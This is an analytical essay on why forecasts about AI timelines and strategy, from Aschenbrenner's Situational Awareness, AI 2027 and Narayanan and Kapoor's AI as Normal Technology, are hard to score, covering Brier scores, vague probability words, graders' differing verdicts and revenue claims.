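# Problems in scoring vague, conditional and self-influencing forecasts about AI strategy

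## What was predicted, and what does it take to score a prediction?

Forecasts about AI strategy cover how soon advanced AI will arrive, how quickly it will spread through the economy, and what governments and companies will do about it. Two groups of writers have made influential forecasts. The AGI-race camp expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all human cognitive work, within a few years. It also expects an accompanying race between the United States and China, which some members want their country to win and others want to prevent. The normal-technology camp expects AI's effects to unfold over decades, as electricity's did, because people and institutions are slow to change how they work.

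By December 2026, several people had tried to grade these forecasts and had reached different results. They disagree partly about facts, but much of the disagreement comes from how the forecasters phrased their claims.

### The texts

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) is a 165-page series of essays by a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The chapter *From GPT-4 to AGI* bases its forecast on past growth in the inputs to OpenAI's language models. Computing power for training had risen about threefold a year (half an order of magnitude), and the efficiency of the algorithms had risen at about the same rate. The chapter also counts gains from "unhobbling", Aschenbrenner's word for changes such as giving a model tools or turning a chatbot into an agent that carries out tasks. It compares the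 abilities of GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler's and those of GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high-school student's, and projects another jump of that size by the end of 2027. Aschenbrenner therefore found it "strikingly plausible" that models could do an AI researcher's job by 2027. The essays predict that automated researchers would then speed up AI research, leading to superintelligence before the end of the decade.

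Aschenbrenner's other central claim, made in a later chapter, *The Project*, was that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of AGI project, with the leading labs merging more or less voluntarily and Congress finding trillions of dollars for chips and power. Aschenbrenner called this claim descriptive, not normative, but also argued at length in the same chapter that the country needs such a project, and called it the only sane option. *Situational Awareness* therefore both predicts a policy and advocates it. Aschenbrenner also had a financial stake in the forecast. Trent Kannegieter noted in *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024) that Aschenbrenner was raising millions for an investment fund based on the same thesis.

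The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (April 2025) is a scenario written by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher; Eli Lifland, a top-ranked competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen; Romeo Dean; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it readable. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese rival. China steals one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027. By March OpenBrain has an AI that codes better than its best engineers, and over the rest of the year its systems overtake humans at everything. The story then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. *AI 2027* recommends neither ending, because its stated goal is predictive accuracy, and it leaves policy advice for later work. It also includes figures that readers can check. In the scenario's 2026, the leading AI company earns $35 billion, the stock market rises 30%, and 10,000 people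 march against AI in Washington.

The main texts on the other side are by Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, who was a graduate student there when they published their book *AI Snake Oil*. Carlett Spike profiled the book in *Professor Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor Explain AI* (2024). The book and the newsletter of the same name mostly criticized other people's claims, but Narayanan and Kapoor occasionally made their own. In a June 2024 newsletter post, they saw "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI", where scaling means training bigger models on more data with more computing power.

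Narayanan and Kapoor's fullest statement of their view is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call it a description of AI, a prediction and a prescription. They predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society, even if the underlying methods improve fast. They recommend building society's resilience and avoiding drastic measures that only make sense if superintelligence is coming. They describe what they take to be the median outcome, but "have not tried to quantify probabilities".

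### What a forecast has to contain

A weather forecast might give a 70% chance of at least one millimetre of rain at Heathrow tomorrow. It specifies an event, a date and a probability, and a weather station will record the rain independently of the forecaster. Forecasters use the term "resolution criteria" for rules, fixed in advance, that state what evidence, by what date, will make a forecast true or false. With good criteria, two graders will reach the same answer even if they are inclined to disagree.

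AI forecasts most often go wrong in how they define the event. Aschenbrenner describes AGI as something like a remote colleague with an expert's abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a much stricter definition, under which AI can do any economically valuable job as well as any human. A system might meet Aschenbrenner's definition years before it met the stricter one. In a later essay, which the Berkman Klein Center (2025) summarized, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AGI is not a clear threshold at all. They repeated the point in a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, by then renamed *AI as Normal Technology*, writing that people may be unable to tell, even afterwards, whether anyone has built AGI.

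That is a problem for their own sentence about scaling, which gives a near-zero probability to an event that they say, in the same post, nobody ever clearly defined. The word "alone" makes the prediction even vaguer, because any company that reaches AGI will surely have done something besides scaling.

Tightening the definition can also make a forecast less informative. Metaculus, a website where people compete at forecasting, ran a question on when machines would reach "human-machine intelligence parity". To make the question gradable, its writers defined parity by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave a 95% chance of that by 2040. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor object that one can learn very little from exam results about whether AI can replace a working professional, so a question like this can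 resolve "yes" without anyone learning what they wanted to know. The objection is fair, but forecasters still need criteria. They can write better ones or use several imperfect measures side by side.

### The Brier score

Once a forecast has all of these parts, the arithmetic is easy. The most common measure is the Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier. Write p for the stated probability and o for the outcome, with o = 1 if the event happens and o = 0 if it does not. The score is

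(p − o)²

and lower is better. A forecaster who says 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who says 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time, which makes 0.25 a handy mark for knowing nothing. Complete confidence earns 0 when it is right and 1 when it is wrong.

Squaring the error may look like a needless complication. It is there to keep forecasters honest. Suppose a forecaster privately believes that an event has probability q but announces p. By their own lights they can expect a score of

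q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on what the forecaster announces, and (p − q)² is smallest, at zero, when p equals q. The forecaster therefore expects to do best by announcing exactly what they believe. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% expects a score of 0.21 if they announce 70%, and a worse score of 0.30 if they announce 100%.

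If the score is instead the absolute difference between p and o, without squaring, the same forecaster expects a penalty of 0.42 from honesty and 0.30 from claiming certainty, so the rule rewards exaggerating confidence. The proof for the Brier score assumes that announcing p does not change the probability of the event.

The logarithmic score is also proper. It depends on the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and it penalizes overconfidence far more harshly. A forecaster who gives 0% to an event that occurs receives an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that no later success can make up for this penalty.

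### Why one outcome says so little

If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, that doesn't show the forecast was wrong, because events given a 70% chance should fail to happen three times in ten. With many forecasts, a grader can check calibration, meaning whether about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happened. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. Imagine 100 events, half of which occur. A forecaster who says 50% each time is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. Another says 90% for fifty events, of which 45 occur, and 10% for the other fifty, of which 5 occur. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but averages 0.09, because they could tell likely events from unlikely ones.

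With a single event, the Brier score mostly rewards whoever leaned toward the actual outcome. Suppose an event has a 40% chance of happening, and Ann forecasts 40% while Bob forecasts 70%. Ann is exactly right, but Bob will still get the better score four times in ten.

The number of questions needed to tell which camp forecasts better depends on how far apart their forecasts are. If events of some kind happen 60% of the time, and one forecaster always says 60% while another always says 70%, it takes about 260 independent questions before the better forecaster has a 95% chance of being ahead. Neither camp has published close to that many independent forecasts. *AI 2027* contains many separate claims, but most of them depend on how fast AI speeds up AI research. Dozens of them will therefore succeed or fail together, depending on whether *AI 2027* is right about that speed. A grader who counts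 each claim as a separate test will greatly overestimate the strength of the evidence.

When events are rare, it can take an impractical number of forecasts to show that one forecaster is better than another. In the same 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster F, who always knows and reports the true probability, and a forecaster G, who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculated that F would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the logarithmic score, and a trillion under the Brier score. These numbers are so large largely because F and G answer different questions in their set-up, so chance differences between the questions outweigh the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, roughly a hundred thousand would be enough. That is still far more than AI strategy can supply, so they are right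 that a good record on everyday questions is weak evidence about someone's estimate of human extinction. Their argument applies less to forecasts about revenue or government projects, where the probabilities are not tiny.

### What "2027" means

Even a date in a forecast's title can mislead. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 45% thinly over later years or never. The modal year, the most likely one, is 2027. The median year, when the cumulative probability reaches 50%, is 2029. The forecaster can truthfully say that 2027 is the most likely year and that there is a 70% chance AGI will not have arrived by the end of it. If AGI has not arrived by then, the forecaster's Brier score on that question is a respectable 0.09.

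*AI 2027* is set earlier than its authors' median forecasts. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explained that Kokotajlo's median for the "intelligence explosion", the point at which AI research by AIs takes off, had moved from 2027 to 2028 during writing. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year, and because changing the story would have been annoying. The other authors had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" case, which, taken literally, means about a one in five chance that things go this quickly. Few people who have heard only the title would guess a probability that low. In November 2025, seven months after publication, the AI Futures Project added a note to its website explaining the difference between mode and median.

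### One sentence from each camp

Aschenbrenner wrote that it is "strikingly plausible" that models will do the work of "an AI researcher/engineer" by 2027. He did not specify how much of the work they would do, or how well. The deadline is the end of 2027 if "by 2027" includes that year, as the chapter's trend lines suggest, and the end of 2026 on a stricter reading. Nobody was appointed to judge the outcome. But the forecast is impossible to score because it gives no numerical probability. "Strikingly plausible" could mean 20% or 60%, so a sympathetic grader can pick whichever number scores better once the outcome is known. If the event does not happen, a 20% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.04, which is excellent, and a 60% forecast gets 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 for a coin flip. If it does happen, the 20% forecast gets 0.64 and the 60% forecast gets 0.16.

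In the normal-technology camp, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, and they quoted the prediction again in their 2025 guide. It is closer to being testable than most, since a tournament could compare Brier scores once someone had decided how big a margin is meaningful. But it has no probability and, more importantly, no date. An AI that beat the best human teams next year would count against the claim, but without a deadline the claim can never be scored as correct.

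Graders of these texts face five problems, of which this kind of vagueness is the most obvious. The second is that some deadlines have not yet passed. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Philipp Dubach's scorecard from May 2026, notes that some of the dates in *Situational Awareness* run to 2027–28 or the end of the decade. The third is that forecasts get revised. *AI 2027* pushed its median back by a year and a half within months of publication, and a grader has to decide which version to mark. The fourth is that some claims are conditional. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, warn that drastic measures against superintelligence will do harm if AI proves to be a normal technology. It is unclear how to score such a claim when the condition fails or when people cannot agree whether it held.

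The last problem is that forecasts can influence their own outcomes. Aschenbrenner predicted a government AGI project to an audience that included people able to start one. *AI 2027* was meant to start a public conversation about steering toward better futures, which could make its own race ending less likely if it worked. Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis "as much a prescription as a prediction". In each case, publishing the prediction might change the chance that it comes true. The proof that honesty earns the best Brier score assumes that publication has no such effect.

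## Why do careful graders reach different verdicts on the same essay?

Between June 2025 and June 2026, four people published gradings of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. They mostly agreed about what had happened since he wrote it, but their verdicts differ. Aschenbrenner never listed his claims, so each grader had to make their own list.

Nathan Delisle's June 2025 audit covers only numbers. Three of its eight quantities are the inputs that Aschenbrenner expected to drive progress: computing power for training, algorithmic efficiency and "unhobbling". The other five are signs of industrial growth: the size of the largest training cluster, investment, chip production, revenue and electricity use. For each, Delisle compared the mid-2025 value implied by Aschenbrenner's growth rates with public data. Delisle concluded that the evidence roughly supported the predicted pace, and left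 open whether the extra inputs would produce the abilities Aschenbrenner expected.

In March 2026, Jamie Harris instead asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to check the main claims against whatever evidence it could find on the web, and had Google's Gemini criticize the result twice. Harris then published accuracy scores grouped by theme and said openly that Claude had done the substantive analysis.

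In the May 2026 scorecard, Dubach gave each prediction a written verdict but no score. Most of the technology and infrastructure predictions had come true or were on course, while most of the political ones had not.

The last of the four is *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, which a writer using the name Edison published in June 2026. It grades eight predictions: three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. Edison stated in advance what evidence would change each grade. Claude helped substantially with the research and drafting, and Edison estimated that AI had probably generated more than 30% of the text.

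These four opinions are not independent, because Edison used Delisle's audit and Harris's evaluation as evidence. Edison's agreement with Delisle about computing power therefore adds little to Delisle's view.

| Claim | Verdicts |
|---|---|
| Training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow about threefold a year | Delisle: roughly supported. Dubach: broadly supported. Edison: on track |
| Investment accelerates toward $1 trillion a year | Delisle: on forecast or slightly ahead. Edison: ahead of forecast |
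| Models make another large jump in ability | Harris: benchmarks met, but no shocking leap. Dubach: benchmark prediction came true. Edison: on track |
| A big tech company earns $100 billion a year from AI by about 2026 | Delisle: first checkpoint met, growth several months behind. Harris: clearest miss. Dubach: Google not there yet. Edison: behind, but no grade given |
| Open models fall further behind | Dubach: right that know-how would spread, wrong about how. Edison: wrong |
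| The US government starts an AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Dubach: unfulfilled so far. Edison: open |

### Choosing and dividing the claims

A grader can change the overall impression by choosing what to grade. Delisle's audit is favorable to Aschenbrenner partly because it covers only computing and industry, where he did best. Harris's first version gave little space to the rivalry with China, but Harris added a section on it after a reader pointed out that the rivalry was central to the argument. Edison admitted to a similar bias, because concrete predictions are the easiest to grade and any scorecard will therefore lean toward numbers and away from strategic claims that may matter more.

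Graders can also reach different verdicts because they divide a claim differently. Edison treated the government AGI project as one prediction and marked it open because the deadline had not passed. Dubach graded its parts separately. The leading labs had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and no coalition of democracies had formed to develop AGI. The government had not used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct private industry, and it had loosened export controls on AI chips when Aschenbrenner expected it to tighten them. Dubach also called the verdict provisional, so the two graders hardly disagree about the facts. But someone counting entries would count one open prediction in Edison's scorecard and five that had not come true in Dubach's.

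Dubach counts one event both for and against Aschenbrenner's forecasts. Aschenbrenner had asked whether America would do the Manhattan Project in the United Arab Emirates, and he meant the answer to be no. In November 2025 the US government authorized the sale of 70,000 advanced Nvidia chips to two Gulf companies. Dubach lists this among the successful predictions, since Aschenbrenner had seen early that the Gulf states would matter. Later in the same piece, Dubach counts the Gulf deals against the political forecast, because they were commercial sales, whereas Aschenbrenner had proposed sharing AI's benefits with non-aligned states. Both points are reasonable, but a scorecard with one mark per event could include only one of them.

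### How near counts as a hit

Delisle measured errors in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Aschenbrenner's trend implied that the largest training cluster of mid-2025 would have about 300,000 chips of the H100 class, Nvidia's leading chip when he wrote. The largest that Delisle could verify had 100,000 to 150,000, which Delisle described as a shortfall of about half an order of magnitude at most. That is a big error for a prediction about 2027, though it sounds small in orders of magnitude. Aschenbrenner expected clusters to grow by half an order of magnitude a year, so a shortfall of two to three times means that this part of the forecast was running seven to eleven months late.

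Even when the data look firm, graders can differ over what to count. Delisle compared the computing power used for Llama 4 Behemoth, a model that Meta was still training, with Aschenbrenner's trend line. By the standard formula, the trend line was nearly six times higher than Behemoth. Including the overhead that the formula leaves out might have put Behemoth right on the line.

### The $100 billion claim

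Revenue forecasts look the easiest to grade because companies publish accounts. In the *Situational Awareness* chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, Aschenbrenner asked when a big tech company such as Google, Microsoft or Meta would reach a $100 billion revenue run rate from AI "products and API". A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, and an API lets other companies' software use a model for a fee.

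He based his answer on OpenAI, whose run rate had reportedly doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion in the six months to February 2024. "Very naively extrapolating", and assuming a company reached $10 billion in early 2025, he arrived at mid-2026. In the chapter's opening summary, he wrote less precisely that companies like Google or Microsoft would "plausibly" get there "by ~2026".

The chapter's arithmetic gives a later date than mid-2026. Growing from $10 billion to $100 billion takes 3.3 doublings, or 20 months at six months each, so a company that starts in early 2025 reaches $100 billion in autumn 2026. Starting from the $2 billion that OpenAI had in February 2024 gives December 2026. A grader can therefore use the chapter to defend any deadline between June and December 2026.

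Harris's evaluation used the earliest deadline. It called revenue Aschenbrenner's clearest miss because he had predicted $100 billion by mid-2026 and the best figure available in March was $60 billion. Harris softened the wording after a reader rightly objected that this was within a factor of two, with months still to go. If revenue doubles every six months, it needs to be at about $71 billion at the end of March to reach $100 billion at the end of June. Starting from $60 billion at that rate, it would reach $100 billion about six weeks after a June deadline but before a December one.

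Whose revenue to count is less clear. Delisle's first checkpoint was $10 billion by early 2025. Microsoft passed it, since its chief executive, Satya Nadella, put the company's AI run rate at $13 billion that January. Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI industry quoted in beSpacific's *Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta to spend $1 trillion in 2027 on AI* (2026), put it at $37 billion by spring 2026. But he attributed at least 71% of that to OpenAI, which pays to use Microsoft's computers. Without OpenAI, Microsoft was earning about $11 billion a year from AI.

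Aschenbrenner's own example suggests that he meant something closer to the smaller number. He imagined a third of Microsoft Office's 350 million paid subscribers buying a $100-a-month AI add-on, which would bring in $140 billion a year. That money would come from office workers who find AI useful, so it would be much stronger evidence of demand than rent paid by an AI developer that is still losing money.

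A generous grader could instead count all cloud computing revenue. Moyo (2026), in *Azure cracks $100bn as AI boosts Microsoft cloud*, reported in July that Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, had passed $100 billion in annual revenue. Google Cloud had taken in $24.8 billion in the June quarter, or about $99 billion a year. On that count the prediction came true at two companies almost exactly on time, although much of the money had nothing to do with AI. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*, reported Azure revenue of $33.2 billion for the September quarter, which is about $133 billion a year. So the 2026 figure for Microsoft alone could range from $11 billion to $133 billion, depending on what the grader includes.

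The middle definition counts everything Microsoft calls AI. By that measure, the company was probably a little over halfway to $100 billion a year by late 2026. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10 billion in the September quarter, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). That is a rate of $40 billion a year, more than Microsoft's entire AI run rate in the spring. If OpenAI still accounted for about 71% of Microsoft's AI revenue, the total would be around $56 billion a year. Microsoft's AI revenue doubled roughly every ten months between January 2025 and spring 2026, and at that pace it would reach $100 billion a year in mid-2027.

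Aschenbrenner's list of big tech companies does not include the AI developers, but their sales fit his phrase "products and API" best. In spring 2026, Edison put OpenAI at about $25 billion a year and Anthropic at nearly $20 billion, and judged that revenue was behind the prediction however it was counted. Anthropic then took in $17 billion in the third quarter alone, as *Fortune* reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). OpenAI was at about $50 billion a year by the end of November, according to *Fortune*'s *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). At those rates, the two companies together were earning roughly $118 billion a year, so a grader who takes the claim to be about AI developers as a group can score it as correct for 2026. Adding Microsoft's AI revenue would count some dollars twice, once when customers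 pay OpenAI and again when OpenAI pays Microsoft.

Estimates for the whole market are even further apart, by a factor of about forty. *reconciling enterprise ai revenue 2025*, a paper on Dubach's website, starts from the research firm Gartner's figure of $1.478 trillion for 2025 and makes one deduction at a time until it reaches the investment firm Menlo's $37 billion.

Read literally, the claim was about one big tech company's AI revenue, and it looks wrong for mid-2026. Microsoft had at most about half the predicted amount, and Dubach found that Google also fell short. But Aschenbrenner called the estimate naive when he made it. Harris at first presented this rough extrapolation as a firm prediction and marked it wrong before it was due.

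### The claim about open models

The only prediction Edison graded "wrong" was that "open source fades" while secret algorithms give America a lasting advantage. Open models are trained models that their developers release for anyone to download. By mid-2026 the best open models, China's DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max, were three to six months behind the best closed models and far cheaper.

Aschenbrenner wrote in *From GPT-4 to AGI* that open source would have "a much harder time competing", but he did not write that open models would fade. In the *Situational Awareness* chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, he predicted "far more divergence ahead" between labs, between countries, and between open and closed models. He expected a few American labs to be far ahead, with an advantage equal to having ten or a hundred times as much computing power, "unless they instantly leak the algorithmic secrets".

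When a commenter argued that the forecast had not so clearly missed, Edison conceded that closed models could keep a real advantage even if open ones did not fade. Edison kept the grade anyway, because it was based on what a careful reader in 2024 would have understood the text to mean, rather than on the narrowest claim Aschenbrenner could fall back on.

That rule is sensible but insufficient, because "more divergence" needs a baseline and "far ahead" needs a unit. Aschenbrenner supplied a unit when he predicted that computing power and algorithms together would improve AI training about tenfold a year. At that rate, a lag of three to six months is a factor of about two or three, and a tenfold advantage would be a lag of a year. So the gap in 2026 was well short of what he predicted for labs that kept their secrets.

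Aschenbrenner had also forecast that the labs would not keep their secrets. Without much better security, he wrote, "we will leak key AGI breakthroughs to the CCP" within 12 to 24 months, and he thought leaks were the likeliest way for China to stay competitive. Security did stay lax and Chinese developers did stay close, roughly as the two passages predict when read together. Dubach read the text this way and gave partial credit. Aschenbrenner was right that know-how would spread but wrong about how, since DeepSeek had caught up through published papers and reverse engineering, not theft.

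Graders can also disagree about distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Edison acknowledged credible allegations that American companies' Chinese rivals do this. A grader could call that a leak, in which case Aschenbrenner's exception applies and the prediction stands. Edison drew the opposite conclusion. The point of the chapter was to protect the lead, and locking up the algorithms would not have done that if anyone can copy a leading model's abilities cheaply from its answers.

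Edison has the stronger argument on open models. Aschenbrenner made no exceptions when he wrote that open source would have a harder time, and developers of open models did not have the trouble he expected. The verdict on China should be more lenient, because the chapter's main warning was that America's lead could easily disappear.

### What probability words mean

Besides deciding what event Aschenbrenner predicted, graders have to decide how confident he was, and his wording varies. The chapter that calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" also states flatly, "We are on course for AGI by 2027". Just after that statement, he warns that "the error bars are large", and earlier he writes of "a very real chance things stall out". Edison's summary reduces all this to "predicted AGI by 2027".

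Intelligence analysts ran into this problem in 1951, when the CIA's estimating office warned that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to set up the office and later ran it, described what followed in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). A State Department official asked Kent what odds he had in mind, and Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean something much less likely. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

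No attack came, so the same sentence would have received an excellent Brier score if scored at the 20% one colleague meant, and a terrible one if scored at the 80% another meant. Kent proposed giving such words fixed meanings, with "probable", for instance, meaning about 75%, give or take 12 points, but many of his colleagues disliked the idea.

In *Superforecasting* (2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner argue that vague words survive partly because they protect the people who use them. Most people treat a 70% forecast as wrong if the event doesn't happen, but someone who says there is "a fair chance" can claim to have been right either way. One of the book's examples is a 2010 open letter in which economists and commentators warned the Federal Reserve that its bond purchases would "risk" inflation. Inflation stayed low for years, but when reporters asked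 the signatories about the letter four years later, they stood by it. They had given no date or amount, and warning of a risk is not the same as predicting that it will happen.

Anthropic made a forecast of this sort in March 2025, when it told the White House's science office that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Such systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published in autumn 2025 by the AI safety group Redwood Research, tried to turn this forecast into something a grader could use.

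It took a good deal of guessing. "We expect" sounded like a probability above 50%. But Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had elsewhere used words like "could", which sounded more like 25% or more. Redwood settled on about 50%. It also inferred what powerful AI would have to be able to do:

- carry out AI research with little or no human help
- do nearly all the remote scientific work at any given company or laboratory in most fields
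- do the great majority of office jobs that people can do remotely

If AI systems obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, Redwood will count the prediction as false. Redwood's estimate at the time was 6%.

If "we expect" means a probability of 50%, Anthropic gave powerful AI arriving by the deadline about eight times the probability that Redwood did (6%), so its arrival would be strong evidence for Anthropic's view of AI progress. If it doesn't arrive, Redwood will have given that outcome 94% and Anthropic 50%, a ratio of less than two. A miss would therefore be fairly weak evidence against Anthropic's view, and Redwood itself warned against reading too much into one. If "we expect" means 25%, the ratio falls to 1.25, and a miss would be almost no evidence. So how graders read "we expect" affects how much they should learn from the result, even when they agree on what happened.

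### After the deadline has passed

One forecast is old enough for us to see whether these problems go away with time. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story about AI with a chapter for each year from 2022 to 2026. He reviewed it in Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview for the magazine *Asterisk*.

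Much of Kokotajlo's essay held up well, and some of its predictions were specific enough for anyone to check. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots by 2026, and in an interview he put the real number in the billions. He predicted American restrictions on chip exports to China for 2024, and they came in 2022.

Other predictions were as hard to grade in 2026 as they had been in 2021. Kokotajlo had expected new chip factories to ease the chip shortage. He thought he had been too optimistic, but said his predictions were "insufficiently quantitative to really judge how wrong or right they were".

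He had also expected a flood of AI propaganda that would split Americans into separate online worlds. He first said he had "basically missed this", then that the effect might be just as large as he had predicted without anyone noticing, or might be negligible. He finally concluded that he had probably been wrong. The people who know how well automated propaganda works are mostly the people running it, and they don't publish their results, so a clearer prediction alone would not have been enough to settle the question.

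Other graders had the same trouble. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) marks 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024, all of them past their dates. Adding up the yearly figures gives 19 correct, 7 wrong and 9, about a quarter, that were "ambiguous or partially correct". (The post's own totals for the wrong and ambiguous categories are each one too low.) Scott Alexander gave a clearer verdict on the same story, writing in Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo "got it all right", but he then listed exceptions, including the propaganda.

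A writer assessing *AI 2027* on the blog Second Thoughts then cited the verdict on propaganda as an admission by one of that scenario's authors. Kokotajlo had to explain that he had been talking about the 2021 story, and that *AI 2027* didn't depict a wave of AI propaganda by mid-2026.

### What precision would cost

Forecasters who write this way have a strong argument that publishing only what a grader could mark would force them to leave out the things that matter most. Kokotajlo's best prediction from 2021 supports them. He foresaw that developers would shift their focus from bigger models to having models work for longer before answering, in groups he called "bureaucracies". People now call these agent frameworks. He also described models writing "notes to self", which researchers came to call chain of thought. It would have been very hard to write resolution criteria for these in 2021,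 when the usual names and tests did not yet exist. A forecaster held to strict standards might have predicted benchmark scores instead, and readers would have learned less.

Kokotajlo told Collier that he fully supports conventional forecasts with dates and probabilities, and that scenarios complement them. Writing a story forces him to think through each step and raises questions he would not otherwise have asked. For example, he began to wonder how chatbots would learn to talk about their own feelings only when he reached that point in the plot. Aschenbrenner gave a similar defence in an interview that Dubach quotes, saying that he tells the "modal story", the single most likely course of events, because it is important to be "concrete and visceral".

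This is a good reason to write scenarios and essays, but a weak reason to leave out probabilities. Kent's office could have printed "65%" next to "a serious possibility", and Anthropic could have put a number after "we expect", while keeping all of the original wording. Even if the event remained a little vague, readers could have used the number to judge how surprised to be by the outcome.

Defining the event takes more work, and the defenders are partly right on this point. Amodei's description of powerful AI includes writing extremely good novels. Redwood's three tests leave novels out, which is sensible because nobody could agree on the result. Redwood invited corrections in case it had misread the prediction, but a company that misses the deadline can still say that the critic who wrote the tests chose the wrong ones. Anthropic could have avoided this by writing its own tests in March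 2025, when it didn't yet know which ones its models would pass.

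## What would count against the claim that AI is a normal technology?

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* gives few dollar figures or dates, so anyone grading it first has to work out what would show it to be wrong. Aschenbrenner's graders could at least start from the figures and dates he gave.

"AI as Normal Technology" presents its thesis as a description, a prediction and a prescription, and only the description and the prediction can be true or false. The prescription is to make society more resilient and to keep AI under human control without drastic measures. To score advice like that, a grader would need to know what would have happened if governments had acted differently.

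The descriptive part of the claim is that AI today is a tool which people control and adopt slowly. The two camps disagree about this even though anyone can check it now. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by Scott Alexander and his co-authors, cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide in AI as Normal Technology cites a survey in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Both figures could be right, since they count different things.

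Even a single study can support either side. One found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, so measured by number of users, it was spreading faster than the personal computer had. But it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that by this measure it may have been spreading more slowly.

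### From invention to impact

The prediction depends on a causal chain with three stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products, such as an editor that helps programmers write code. During diffusion, people and organizations learn to use the products and adapt their habits, workflows and rules to them. Narayanan and Kapoor think each stage has its own speed limit, and that the organizational and legal changes are the hardest to speed up. They note that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology.

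In slides for a World Bank conference, drawn from the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption and later adaptation. He gives each stage, from methods to adaptation, its own measure: benchmarks for methods, "uplift" studies of how much a product helps its users, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for adaptation.

Since AI changes society only at the end of this chain, faster invention alone does not bring the changes much closer. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore discount most of the news that changes other people's views. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, interest in their essay surged. They told their new readers that a weak model did not support the thesis and that a breakthrough the next day would not undermine it. They wrote in the essay that their argument applies "even if progress in AI methods can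 be arbitrarily sped up", so the acceleration in AI research that METR reported in November 2026 does not refute them either.

In the introduction to their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say they have not tried to quantify probabilities but have tried to make predictions that can show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. The essay puts no dates on the main predictions. The clearest dates are in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), a statement they wrote with their rivals. It defines "strong AGI" as systems that learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything humans can, only faster and cheaper.

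| Claim | Source | Deadline | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's economic effects take decades | Knight First Amendment Institute | None | A lasting jump in economic growth within a few years |
| Organizations stay slow to use AI where mistakes are costly | Knight First Amendment Institute | None | Hospitals, courts and insurers soon handing such decisions to new AI models |
| AI cannot meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting geopolitical events | Knight First Amendment Institute | None | A clear win over the best human teams |
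| In early 2029 the world looks much as it did in 2025, and AI cannot independently discover new science | Kapoor and colleagues | Early 2029 | Mass replacement of workers, or a discovery by AI working alone |
| Nobody develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade | Kapoor and colleagues | November 2035 | Strong AGI in use |
| Humans still do many jobs better than the best AIs | Kapoor and colleagues | 2075 | AI ahead in nearly every job |

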